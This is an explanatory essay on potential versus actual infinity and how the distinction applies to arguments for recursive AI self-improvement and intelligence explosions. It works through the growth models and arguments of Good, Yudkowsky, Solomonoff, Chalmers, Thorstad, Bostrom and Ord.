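# Potential and actual infinity in arguments about unbounded AI self-improvement

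## What are potential and actual infinity?

Potential infinity and actual infinity are two ways of understanding the infinite in philosophy and mathematics, a distinction that comes from Aristotle. A potential infinity is a process that can always continue, though every stage it reaches is finite. An actual infinity is an infinite quantity or collection that exists as a complete whole. For example, a person who counts can always add one but has only ever counted finitely many numbers, whereas the set of all whole numbers, if it exists, is already infinite without anyone counting it. The distinction is useful in current debates about artificial intelligence because some people infer from "each system can build a better one" that "capability becomes unlimited".

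Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whether people still do nearly all the work or AI runs the loop alone, and whether the gains accelerate or gradually stop.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that results from AI self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase for the case "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". The meaning of this definition depends on whether the infinity is potential or actual.

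### From Aristotle to Cantor

In the *Physics* (III.6) Aristotle wrote that with the infinite "there is always another and another to be taken", each of them finite. His main example is division. A line can be halved, then one of the halves can be halved, and so on without end, but the number of cuts made is always finite. He compared this to the Olympic games, which exist by one event following another. He also warned that "potential" does not have its usual sense here. Bronze that is potentially a statue may one day be a statue, but the cuts can never all have been made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Infinite* illustrates this with a potential swimmer, who can become an actual swimmer, whereas a potential infinity cannot become an actual infinity.

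A mortal person can't go on cutting a line forever. *Actual and Potential Infinity* (Linnebo and Shapiro, 2019) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who says the line is potentially infinite because of its structure. Wherever the cutting stops, he says, there remain cuts that someone could have made. On Lear's reading, a potential infinity requires only that further steps remain possible, whether or not anyone takes them.

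Aristotle distinguished two ways of adding without end. Take half of a stick, then half of what is left, and so on, and lay the pieces together. The pile grows at every step and never outgrows the stick. If the pieces are all of one size, however, they will use up any finite stick. He believed that the cosmos was finite, and concluded that no length could grow past every bound, because it would become bigger than the heavens. Even a potential infinity needed room in the world. (The standard reading of Aristotle has its critics: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) mentions an argument by Rosen that his principles leave space for actually infinite multiplicities.)

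Most leading mathematicians held some version of this view into the nineteenth century. Leibniz explained that calling terms infinitely many means that "there are more than any specific number", and does not give a number of them. Gauss protested in 1831 "against the use of infinite magnitude as something completed".

Georg Cantor's work from the 1870s onward led mathematicians to accept completed infinities. He treated an infinite collection as a single finished object, a set, and gave it a size. Two sets have the same size when their members can be paired with none left over. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on matches the whole numbers with the even numbers, so the set of even numbers is as large as the set of whole numbers that contains it. Earlier thinkers had considered this a paradox, but in 1888 Richard Dedekind used the property to define infinite sets. Cantor also showed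 that the real numbers, which include all the decimals, form a larger set than the whole numbers, so infinite sets can differ in size.

An old objection held that infinite numbers would "annihilate" finite ones, because adding a finite number *a* to an infinite number *b* would leave *b* unchanged, when *a* + *b* should be larger than *b*. *His Mathematics and Philosophy of the Infinite* recounts Cantor's reply that expecting infinite numbers to obey the arithmetic of finite ones is a fallacy. His view prevailed, and standard set theory has an axiom to the effect that the whole numbers form a set.

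Cantor wanted actual infinity to be accepted, and he also argued that potential infinity depends on it. He reasoned that a varying quantity needs a domain of values to vary over, and that this domain cannot itself vary, so every potential infinite "presupposes an actual infinite".

### Linnebo and Shapiro's modal account

After Cantor, it became unclear whether "potentially infinite" had a distinct meaning. The philosopher Karl-Georg Niebergall, whom Linnebo and Shapiro quote, complained that nobody had given the phrase a clear sense, because a collection is either finite or infinite. He allowed that a definition in terms of possibility might be worth trying, and Linnebo and Shapiro develop one.

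They picture mathematical objects as coming into being in stages, with nothing ever disappearing. The sign □ means "at every stage that could follow", and ◇ means "at some stage that could follow"; both include the present stage. ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", and SUCC(*m*, *n*) means that *n* is the number immediately after *m*. Aristotle's view of the numbers then comes out as two claims. The first is:

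□∀*m* ◇∃*n* SUCC(*m*, *n*)

In words: necessarily, for any number there could be a next one. The second is:

¬◇∀*m* ∃*n* SUCC(*m*, *n*)

There could not be a stage at which every number has a next one. A stage of that kind, if it held any number at all, would have to hold the next, and the one after that, and so on without end. It would be an actual infinity. People who believe that the numbers can be completed assert exactly what Aristotle denied:

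◇∀*m* ∃*n* SUCC(*m*, *n*)

Defenders of potential infinity and defenders of actual infinity agree that any number could have a successor. They disagree about whether there could be a stage at which every number already has one, and the point they agree on does not settle this. The same distinction applies to division. However far someone has cut a stick, each part could have a smaller part, but on Aristotle's view there could be no stage at which every part already has one.

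Ordinary mathematics states "every number has a successor" without □ or ◇, as ∀*m* ∃*n* SUCC(*m*, *n*). Linnebo and Shapiro treat this as shorthand for the first formula, with "there is" short for "there could be". They show that all of classical first-order logic, the usual logic of "every" and "some", stays valid on this reading, so a believer in merely potential infinity can keep whatever a mathematician proves about each number in that logic. But the Aristotelian has to reject Cantor's claim that there are some things that together are all the numbers. Those things would have to be present at a single stage, and a later stage would contain a number that was not among them.

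Linnebo and Shapiro assume that an object that can be produced now can still be produced later, whatever else is produced first. They restrict this assumption to mathematics, where nothing gets used up. They contrast it with baking, where a cook who has enough flour and eggs for either bread or a cake may be unable to make the cake after making the bread. AI research is closer to baking, because it uses up chips, power, money and time. The claim that there could always be a better AI system is a premise about the world and needs evidence, unlike the claim that there could always be a next number, which follows from what numbers are.

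### Two orders of quantifiers

Two sentences about capability show the same contrast without modal logic. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of the best AI system at time *t*, and let *L* be any finite level.

∀*L* ∃*t*: *C*(*t*) > *L*. For every level *L* there is a time *t* at which capability exceeds *L*.

∃*t* ∀*L*: *C*(*t*) > *L*. There is a time *t* at which capability exceeds every *L*.

The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "there is". When "every level" comes first, the time may depend on the level, and a higher level may need a later time. When "there is a time" comes first, a single time must work for all levels. The second claim is much stronger, because it implies the first but does not follow from it. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a short teaching note, points out that if everyone likes someone, it does not follow that there is someone whom everyone likes. Logicians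 call this mistaken inference a quantifier shift. *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy* identifies a case involving time in Thomas Aquinas, who reasoned from "each thing at some time fails to exist" to "at some time nothing exists".

The stronger claim can be true only if capability takes an infinite value at some moment. If *C*(*t*) is an ordinary number at every time *t*, the claim is false however steep the curve, because capability at *t* does not exceed the level *C*(*t*) + 1. The weaker claim can be true even if capability is finite at every moment.

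Medieval logicians distinguished two uses of the word "infinite". *The Logic of Categorematic and Syncategorematic Infinity* (Uckelman 2013) quotes the philosopher A. W. Moore's explanation of them. To use "infinite" categorematically is to say that something surpasses every finite measure; to use it syncategorematically is to say that, given any finite measure, something surpasses it. Uckelman, following Peter Geach, calls it a mistake to equate this distinction with the one between actual and potential infinity, because the medieval terms classify uses of a word, while "actual" and "potential" classify things in the world. The same caution applies to the two sentences about capability. "For every number there is a larger one" is true of both Cantor's completed set and Aristotle's never-completed count, so a sentence of that form leaves open whether anything has been completed. The sentence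 that begins "there is a time" does commit its user to an infinite quantity.

### Three cases

Claims that a process "goes on for ever" or "goes to infinity" can describe quite different behaviour. Three small examples separate the possibilities.

| Rule | Some values | Does it exceed every finite level? | Is there a date before which it does so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/2ⁿ, for *n* = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 | No, it stays below 1 | No |
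| *n*, for *n* = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No, if each step takes equal time |
| 1/(1 − *t*), for *t* = 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 | 1, 2, 10, 100 | Yes | Yes, *t* = 1 |

The sequence 1 − 1/2ⁿ is endless but bounded. Each term is larger than the one before, but none reaches 1. Suppose that *n* counts generations of AI systems and the terms measure their capability. Then every system can build a better one, but capability still has a ceiling, a finite level that it approaches or reaches but cannot exceed. Aristotle's pile of ever-smaller pieces of stick grows in the same way. So the premise that each system can build a better one does not imply even the weaker of the two quantified claims.

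Shrinking gains add up to a limited total only if they shrink fast enough. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the gains shrink towards zero, but the total passes 2 at the fourth term, 3 at the eleventh and 4 at the thirty-first, and it eventually passes any bound.

The sequence *n* is endless and unbounded. It exceeds 1,000 at step 1,001 and every other level at some step, but there is no step at which it has exceeded them all. Mathematicians write that its limit is +∞, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means only that for every number *M* the terms eventually exceed *M*. The sequence has no limit among the real numbers, and +∞ is an extra element that mathematicians sometimes add to the end of the number line. This +∞ marks a direction of growth, so it also differs from Cantor's infinite numbers, which measure how many elements a set has.

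If capability follows the curve 1/(1 − *t*), it grows without bound as *t* approaches 1. Its value is 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. It reaches any level *L* above 1 at *t* = 1 − 1/*L*, so it passes every finite level before *t* = 1. A date of this kind in a model is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. The curve alone does not give a time at which capability exceeds every level, though a singularity is easily mistaken for one. The value is finite at each moment before *t* = 1, and at *t* = 1 the formula divides by zero, which is undefined in the real numbers. The curve does imply that there is a date *T* such that, for every level *L*, capability exceeds *L* at some time before *T*. This claim lies between the two quantified claims in strength. An infinite value at *T* itself requires the further assumptions that the process lasts until *T* and that its value there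 is +∞.

The third case contains the other two kinds of behaviour. At times 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, the curve has the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. Both sequences continue without end, but the times stay below 1 while the values grow without bound. To reach *t* = 1, the process would have to complete infinitely many doublings, which would make it a supertask, an infinite sequence of steps completed in a finite time.

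### Why the distinction matters even if actual infinities exist

The distinction between potential and actual infinity matters for arguments about self-improvement even if one accepts infinite sets. Linnebo and Shapiro accept them, and say they have no wish to leave what David Hilbert called the paradise Cantor created. A premise about a process still does not justify a claim about its completion. Set theory does not change this, because the existence of a set of all whole numbers does not imply that anyone has finished counting them.

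Cantor's argument about domains also doesn't show that endless improvement leads to infinite capability. Even if a variable capability presupposes an actually infinite range of levels, it can pass through those levels forever and have a finite value at each one. A completed infinite collection need not contain anything infinite. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and each one is finite. A line one metre long has infinitely many points but a finite length.

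There is also a gap between the evidence and the claim that the process has no last step. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration. Such gains also do not establish that every later system could have a better successor. Linnebo and Shapiro discuss the mathematician Hermann Weyl's remark that, since no one can run through all the numbers, a truth about every number has to rest on what it is to be a number. The equivalent for AI would be a law of growth that holds at every level of capability, but the record of past systems covers only the levels they have reached.

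People who write equations in which capability goes to infinity at a finite date seldom claim that it would really become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and he thinks the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some point before that date.

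## Do arguments for an intelligence explosion assume a completed infinity?

Most of the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion do not assume a completed infinity. They conclude that AI will reach some very high level of capability, and that level is finite. With *C*(*t*) again standing for the capability of the best AI system at time *t*, their conclusion has this form:

∃*t*: *C*(*t*) > *L*₀. There is a time *t* at which capability exceeds *L*₀.

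Here *L*₀ is one particular level, such as a thousand times the human level. This claim is weaker than "for every level there is a time at which capability exceeds it", and much weaker than "there is a time at which capability exceeds every level". A process that stops after finitely many steps can make it true.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument that most later writers start from. It runs as follows:

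1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

Good leaves the repetition in step 4 implicit, as Ord points out. The repetition also needs support, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) provides part of that support in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then any machine beyond the best that people can design is also better than that first one. Repeating the argument for later machines requires the assumption that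 a more intelligent designer can always produce a better design. This assumption can fail, because a more skilled designer may only reach the same design sooner or with fewer resources, and if some design is the best possible, no designer can improve on it.

Even if every system can design a better one, capability may have a ceiling, because the improvements can shrink, as they do in the sequence 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Improvement may also be slow. If each system is one unit better than the last but takes twice as long to build, starting from one year, then ten improvements take 1,023 years and twenty take more than a million. Capability would eventually pass every finite level, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

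Good's argument therefore requires improvements that are large enough and quick enough, but only finitely many of them. Machines can leave human intelligence far behind and still be finitely intelligent. Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which requires only that machines take over the work of inventing. His argument is incomplete, but he does not treat an endless process as finished.

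### The speed explosion

A second argument concerns how fast AI systems run. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and quotes a short version from "Staring into the Singularity", a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk. In numbered steps:

1. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers.
2. AI designers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling halves the calendar time that they need for the next one.
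3. This pattern holds for every doubling.
4. So, once AI matches people, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and they all happen within four years.

The four years are the sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. After *n* doublings, speed is 2ⁿ times its starting value and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The model therefore has a finite-time singularity at four years. Its premises support its conclusion that speed passes every finite level before that date, but they don't imply that speed is infinite at four years, for the same reason as with the curve 1/(1 − *t*).

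The feedback in step 2 is essential. Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing capacity to double about every 18 months, is exponential, so under it capacity is finite at every date. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains that a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential.

Almost all of the doublings in Yudkowsky's series happen just before the end:

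| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Time left until the four-year date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 32 | about 6½ weeks |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2 minutes |

Someone who trusts the pattern for only ten doublings can still forecast a thousandfold increase in speed, which would arrive less than two days before the singularity. Assuming infinitely many further doublings makes almost no difference to the timing, but it makes the premise much harder to believe, because step 3 then has to hold at speeds that no physical computer could reach.

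Eleven years before Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had put a similar feedback loop into equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines. Then:

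d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when a dollar buys more computing. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set the constant *a* (he wrote it *A*) to (ln 2)/4, so that a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, which was roughly the trend of his time. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x* in terms of *c*, and substituting the result back leaves a single equation:

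d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the *c*² term, *c* goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 11 years for *R* = 0.1, or buying a tenth of the human community's capacity each year at the starting price. It takes about 4½ years with ten times that spending and about 21½ years with a tenth of it.

Solomonoff did not forecast an infinite community. He wrote that when infinities of this kind occur in science, they usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. He considered the critical assumption to be that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. This had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that only faith based on past performance supported the expectation that more would be discovered. "Though infinity is a bit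 high", he concluded, growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years seemed very likely. In his equation, *c* reaches 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so his forecast does not depend on the equation being valid for those last six weeks.

### Chalmers's steps of a minimum size

Chalmers gives the most explicit version of the argument from intelligence:

1. There will be AI, meaning AI of at least human level.
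2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers puts a time limit on each premise, allowing centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each of the two later steps. Each premise also has an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to continue.

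The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink exponentially with each generation, in which case intelligence would approach a limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that he had ruled this out by stipulating a positive number δ such that every system exceeds the one before it by at least δ. Crossing a gap of size *G* therefore takes a finite number of generations, at most *G*/δ rounded up. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 73 generations are enough for a thousandfold increase.

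The stipulation answers McDermott's formal point, but it strengthens the premise that each system will have a successor, because the successor must now be better by at least δ. If this holds for every generation, intelligence eventually passes every finite level. That would be a potential infinity, which is more than Chalmers needs. He could assume the premise for only the first 73 generations and still reach a thousandfold increase. He also lists limited resources among the possible defeaters, so he does not predict that the sequence will go on forever.

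McDermott also doubted that anyone could extend a method for building AI without limit. Chalmers replied that he had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small, finite extension is enough.

### Who speaks of infinity, and how

Yudkowsky's 1996 article comes closest to treating an endless process as finished. The passage that Chalmers quotes lists shrinking intervals down to "1.5 months", followed by an ellipsis and the word "Singularity". But the list has no last item, so no doubling in it brings about the Singularity. When he announced the article, Yudkowsky (1996) promised to explain why it is futile to discuss "Life After Singularity", as if the series ended at a moment that something could follow. His reason was that people could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, which would be equally true if those beings were only finitely fast. Yudkowsky has since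 called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky does not endorse the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

Chalmers describes a completed infinity in more detail than Yudkowsky does, but only as a hypothetical case. He supposes that within two years of subjective time a machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this principle is "indefinitely extensible". Then, he writes, within four years "there will have been an infinite number of generations". He then says that the laws of physics rule this out. He concludes that speed and intelligence might still reach the limits set by physics, which may be far beyond human capacity. In the rest of the paper, he uses "singularity" for Good's kind of intelligence explosion, whether or not it diverges to infinity. In his later reply, Chalmers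 recalls being fascinated early on by the idea that human history might be heading towards one final point, and says he is somewhat disappointed that this idea is less prominent in later discussions.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described the singularity in 2012 as infinite progress in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in much the same way. Such definitions are ambiguous, though not mistaken, because they fit both a curve that passes every finite level before a certain date and a value that is infinite on the date itself. They also give no reason to expect that either will happen.

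Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity" for this event, made a weaker claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected more intelligent entities to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Shrinking intervals do not always add up to a finite time. If successive generations took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, there would be no date by which all of them had finished.

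Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the singularity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, explicitly rejects a literal infinity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon around a black hole. He wrote that density at the horizon is finite, and only high enough to make it difficult to see past from outside. His singularity is therefore a limit on what people today can foresee. In an appendix to the book, he had derived formulas that allow hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A supporter of such models complained in a 2011 blog post, *singularity as phase transition*, that Kurzweil promptly dismissed this result because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter".

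### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

Without infinity, the argument still depends on the assumption that growth will continue across a very large but finite range. Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist his argument was to question the proportionality thesis, and the philosopher David Thorstad does this at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

Thorstad states the hypothesis in finite terms, as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above that of the average human. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two supporters he cites, set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude, or seven to ten doublings. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is a strong claim and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence it needs, though he does not argue that such growth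 is physically impossible.

Rapid growth often levels off. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which continued hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Extrapolating mid-twentieth-century growth would have been a mistake, even though the curve had fitted the past well.

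Research also tends to become harder as it advances. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and none are put back. In the 1950s the US drug regulator approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. AI systems might be better than human researchers at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them.

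A single slow component can limit the speed of the whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that cannot be sped up, it can become at most ten times faster, even if every other step becomes infinitely fast. Likewise, AI could speed up all of AI research a thousandfold only if no more than a thousandth of the original work stayed at its old pace. Some of that work involves mining materials, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. There are also physical constraints, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

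Thorstad's last general objection is that intelligence may not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Princeton CITP made the same objection to Good's argument, noting that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially.

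Thorstad then examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in design ability can make a large difference to what gets designed. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad calls this argument local because it considers one moment in the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, whereas the thesis concerns every stage of a long process. He adds that Chalmers substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

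The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a different argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, making growth proportional to the square of intelligence. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. To support the assumption of falling recalcitrance, he supposes that AI capability has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since it rose 18-fold for hardware, and that doubling hardware does not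 double intelligence. On his reading of the record, recalcitrance has risen.

### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's criticism is most effective against hyperbolic growth, but Chalmers does not need growth that fast. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so steady exponential growth would be enough for him. If each generation were 10% better than the last, a thousandfold increase would take 73 generations, or about 30 years at one generation every five months. Computing capacity provides a precedent for exponential growth over a longer range, with 33 doublings in roughly fifty years by Princeton CITP's count. However, people sustained that trend by adding more and more effort, and it concerns hardware rather than intelligence.

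Whether the chess evidence shows slow growth depends on the scale of measurement. A lead of 100 rating points means that the stronger player should win about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Linear growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens the inference from linear gains to slow growth in intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence grew exponentially. Thorstad is still right to ask anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence to specify the scale and explain why a thousandfold increase on that scale would have the effects they predict.

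His objection to the Turing example is also hard to answer. One comparison from the early days of computing cannot support a law about every later generation, or even about the next 73. Such a law would need evidence from systems that already help design their successors, and Chalmers had none in 2010.

Diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent acceleration. Ord discusses models of AI research that include them, in which β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at once. Doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, and λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers, any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, each gain in their efficiency lets the same computers do the work of more researchers.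 With computing power held fixed, efficiency *A* then follows the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and the growth exponent *p* is 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.5, *p* would be 1.3, and progress would accelerate even though each new idea was harder to find than the last.

Thorstad knows that some models of this kind include diminishing returns, but he worries that even a modest rate of decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. In Ord's equation, both the decline and the growth in the number of AI researchers compound, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The equation describes the efficiency of AI systems that already match human researchers, so it doesn't determine how quickly their intelligence would rise. It also doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Ord points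 out that a hyperbolic curve might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability, because so much of the growth happens near the end.

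## When does a growth equation reach infinity at a finite date?

In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, capability *A* goes to infinity at a finite date if the growth exponent *p* is greater than 1, and stays finite at every date if *p* is 1 or less.

### Solving the equation

Let *A*₀ be the value of *A* at time 0, and let *k* be a positive constant that sets the pace.

1. Put everything that involves *A* on one side: *A*^(−*p*) d*A* = *k* d*t*.
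2. Integrate both sides from time 0 to time *t*. If *p* is not 1, the result is (*A*^(1−*p*) − *A*₀^(1−*p*))/(1 − *p*) = *kt*.
3. Rearrange: *A*^(1−*p*) = *A*₀^(1−*p*) − (*p* − 1)*kt*.

When *p* is greater than 1, the right-hand side of the last equation falls at a steady rate. It reaches zero at this date:

*T* = *A*₀^(1−*p*)/(*k*(*p* − 1))

The left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of *A*, so it can approach zero only if *A* grows without bound. *T* is therefore the date of the singularity. When *p* is less than 1, the right-hand side rises instead, and *A* grows like a power of time (roughly as *t*² if *p* is 1/2). When *p* is 1, step 2 would divide by zero. The integral of 1/*A* is the natural logarithm of *A*, so the solution is *A* = *A*₀e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth.

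The doubling times explain why *p* = 1 is the dividing line. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. If *p* is 2, every doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months. If *p* is 1.1, each takes about 93% as long. In both cases the durations add up to a finite total. If *p* is 1, all doublings take equally long, so no date comes after all of them.

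If *A*₀ is 1, *k* is 1 per year and *p* is 1.1, the solution is *A* = (1 − 0.1*t*)^(−10), which has a singularity at ten years. The table compares this solution with those for *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 1.

| Level of *A* | Reached when *p* = 0.9 | Reached when *p* = 1 | Reached when *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 10⁶ | 29.8 years | 13.8 years | 7.5 years |
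| 10¹⁰ | 90 years | 23.0 years | 9 years |
| 10²⁰ | 990 years | 46.1 years | 9.9 years |
| Singularity | none | none | 10 years |

The equation with *p* = 1.1 can be accurate until *A* reaches a million and false afterwards. For example, multiplying its right-hand side by (1 − *A*/10⁹) caps *A* at one billion and removes the singularity. The altered curve reaches a million about two and a half hours later than the original. A forecaster who predicts a millionfold increase within eight years can use either equation.

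### A test for any growth equation

A power of *A* is only one possible form for the feedback. Ord considers the general equation d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any function that is positive at every level from *A*₀ upwards. At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding these times together gives the time needed to climb from *A*₀ to any level *L*:

*t*(*L*) = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to *L*

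The curve has a singularity if and only if the integral converges, meaning that this total stays below some fixed bound however high *L* is. For *f*(*A*) = *kA*^*p*, the integral converges only when *p* is greater than 1, which agrees with the solution above.

Ord uses the test to show that growth can be faster than any exponential and still have no singularity. His example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. The growth rate, (d*A*/d*t*)/*A*, is log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(*A* log *A*) is log(log *A*), which has no upper bound, so *A* is still finite at every date. Writing *u* for log *A* turns the equation into d*u*/d*t* = *u*, so *u* grows exponentially and *A* is the exponential of an exponential. If *A* starts at e, or about 2.7, and time is in years, *A* passes 1,600 after two years and 10⁶⁴ after five. After ten years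 it has more than 9,500 digits.

Ord thinks this form could arise if *A* counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. With *f*(*A*) = *A*(log *A*)², the integral converges, and a process that starts at *A* = e reaches infinity after exactly one year.

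A curve can also stay low until just before its singularity. The equation d*A*/d*t* = e^*A*, with *A* = 0 at *t* = 0, has the solution *A* = −log(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at *t* = 1. If *t* is in years, *A* is only about 17 one second before the singularity. The presence of a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how high a curve will be on any date people might plan for.

### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

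The integral in the test covers every level up to infinity, but measurements of progress stop at the highest level reached so far. Changing *f* above that level can create or remove a singularity without affecting any of those measurements. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period are not enough to determine whether a process will explode, unless one makes strong assumptions about the form of *f*.

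Researchers can try to measure the elasticity of progress, which is the percentage by which d*A*/d*t* rises when *A* rises by 1%. If *f* is a power of *A*, the elasticity equals *p* at every level of *A*, so one measurement is enough to find it. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log *A*, which is about 1.07 when *A* is a million and approaches 1 as *A* grows, without reaching it. Someone who measured 1.07 and assumed a power law would wrongly predict a singularity for this process.

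Comparing speeds can be just as misleading. Between *A* = 4 and *A* = 10¹⁵, *A* log *A* is larger than *A*^1.1, so the process without a singularity improves faster throughout that range. *A*^1.1 becomes larger only at about *A* = 3 × 10¹⁵.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about measurement. They propose estimating the elasticity from records of computing power, data and benchmark scores, and describe the resulting predictions as falsifiable. They prove that if d*A*/d*t* is always at least *aA*^*p*, with *a* positive and *p* greater than 1, then *A* reaches infinity no later than time *A*₀^(1−*p*)/(*a*(*p* − 1)). The proof is sound, but its premise has to hold at every level of *A* and can be tested only at the levels the records cover. Jafari and colleagues also look for upper bounds on growth, based on physical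 limits such as the energy needed for computation. These bounds are better suited to the problem because the laws of physics also apply at levels no system has reached.

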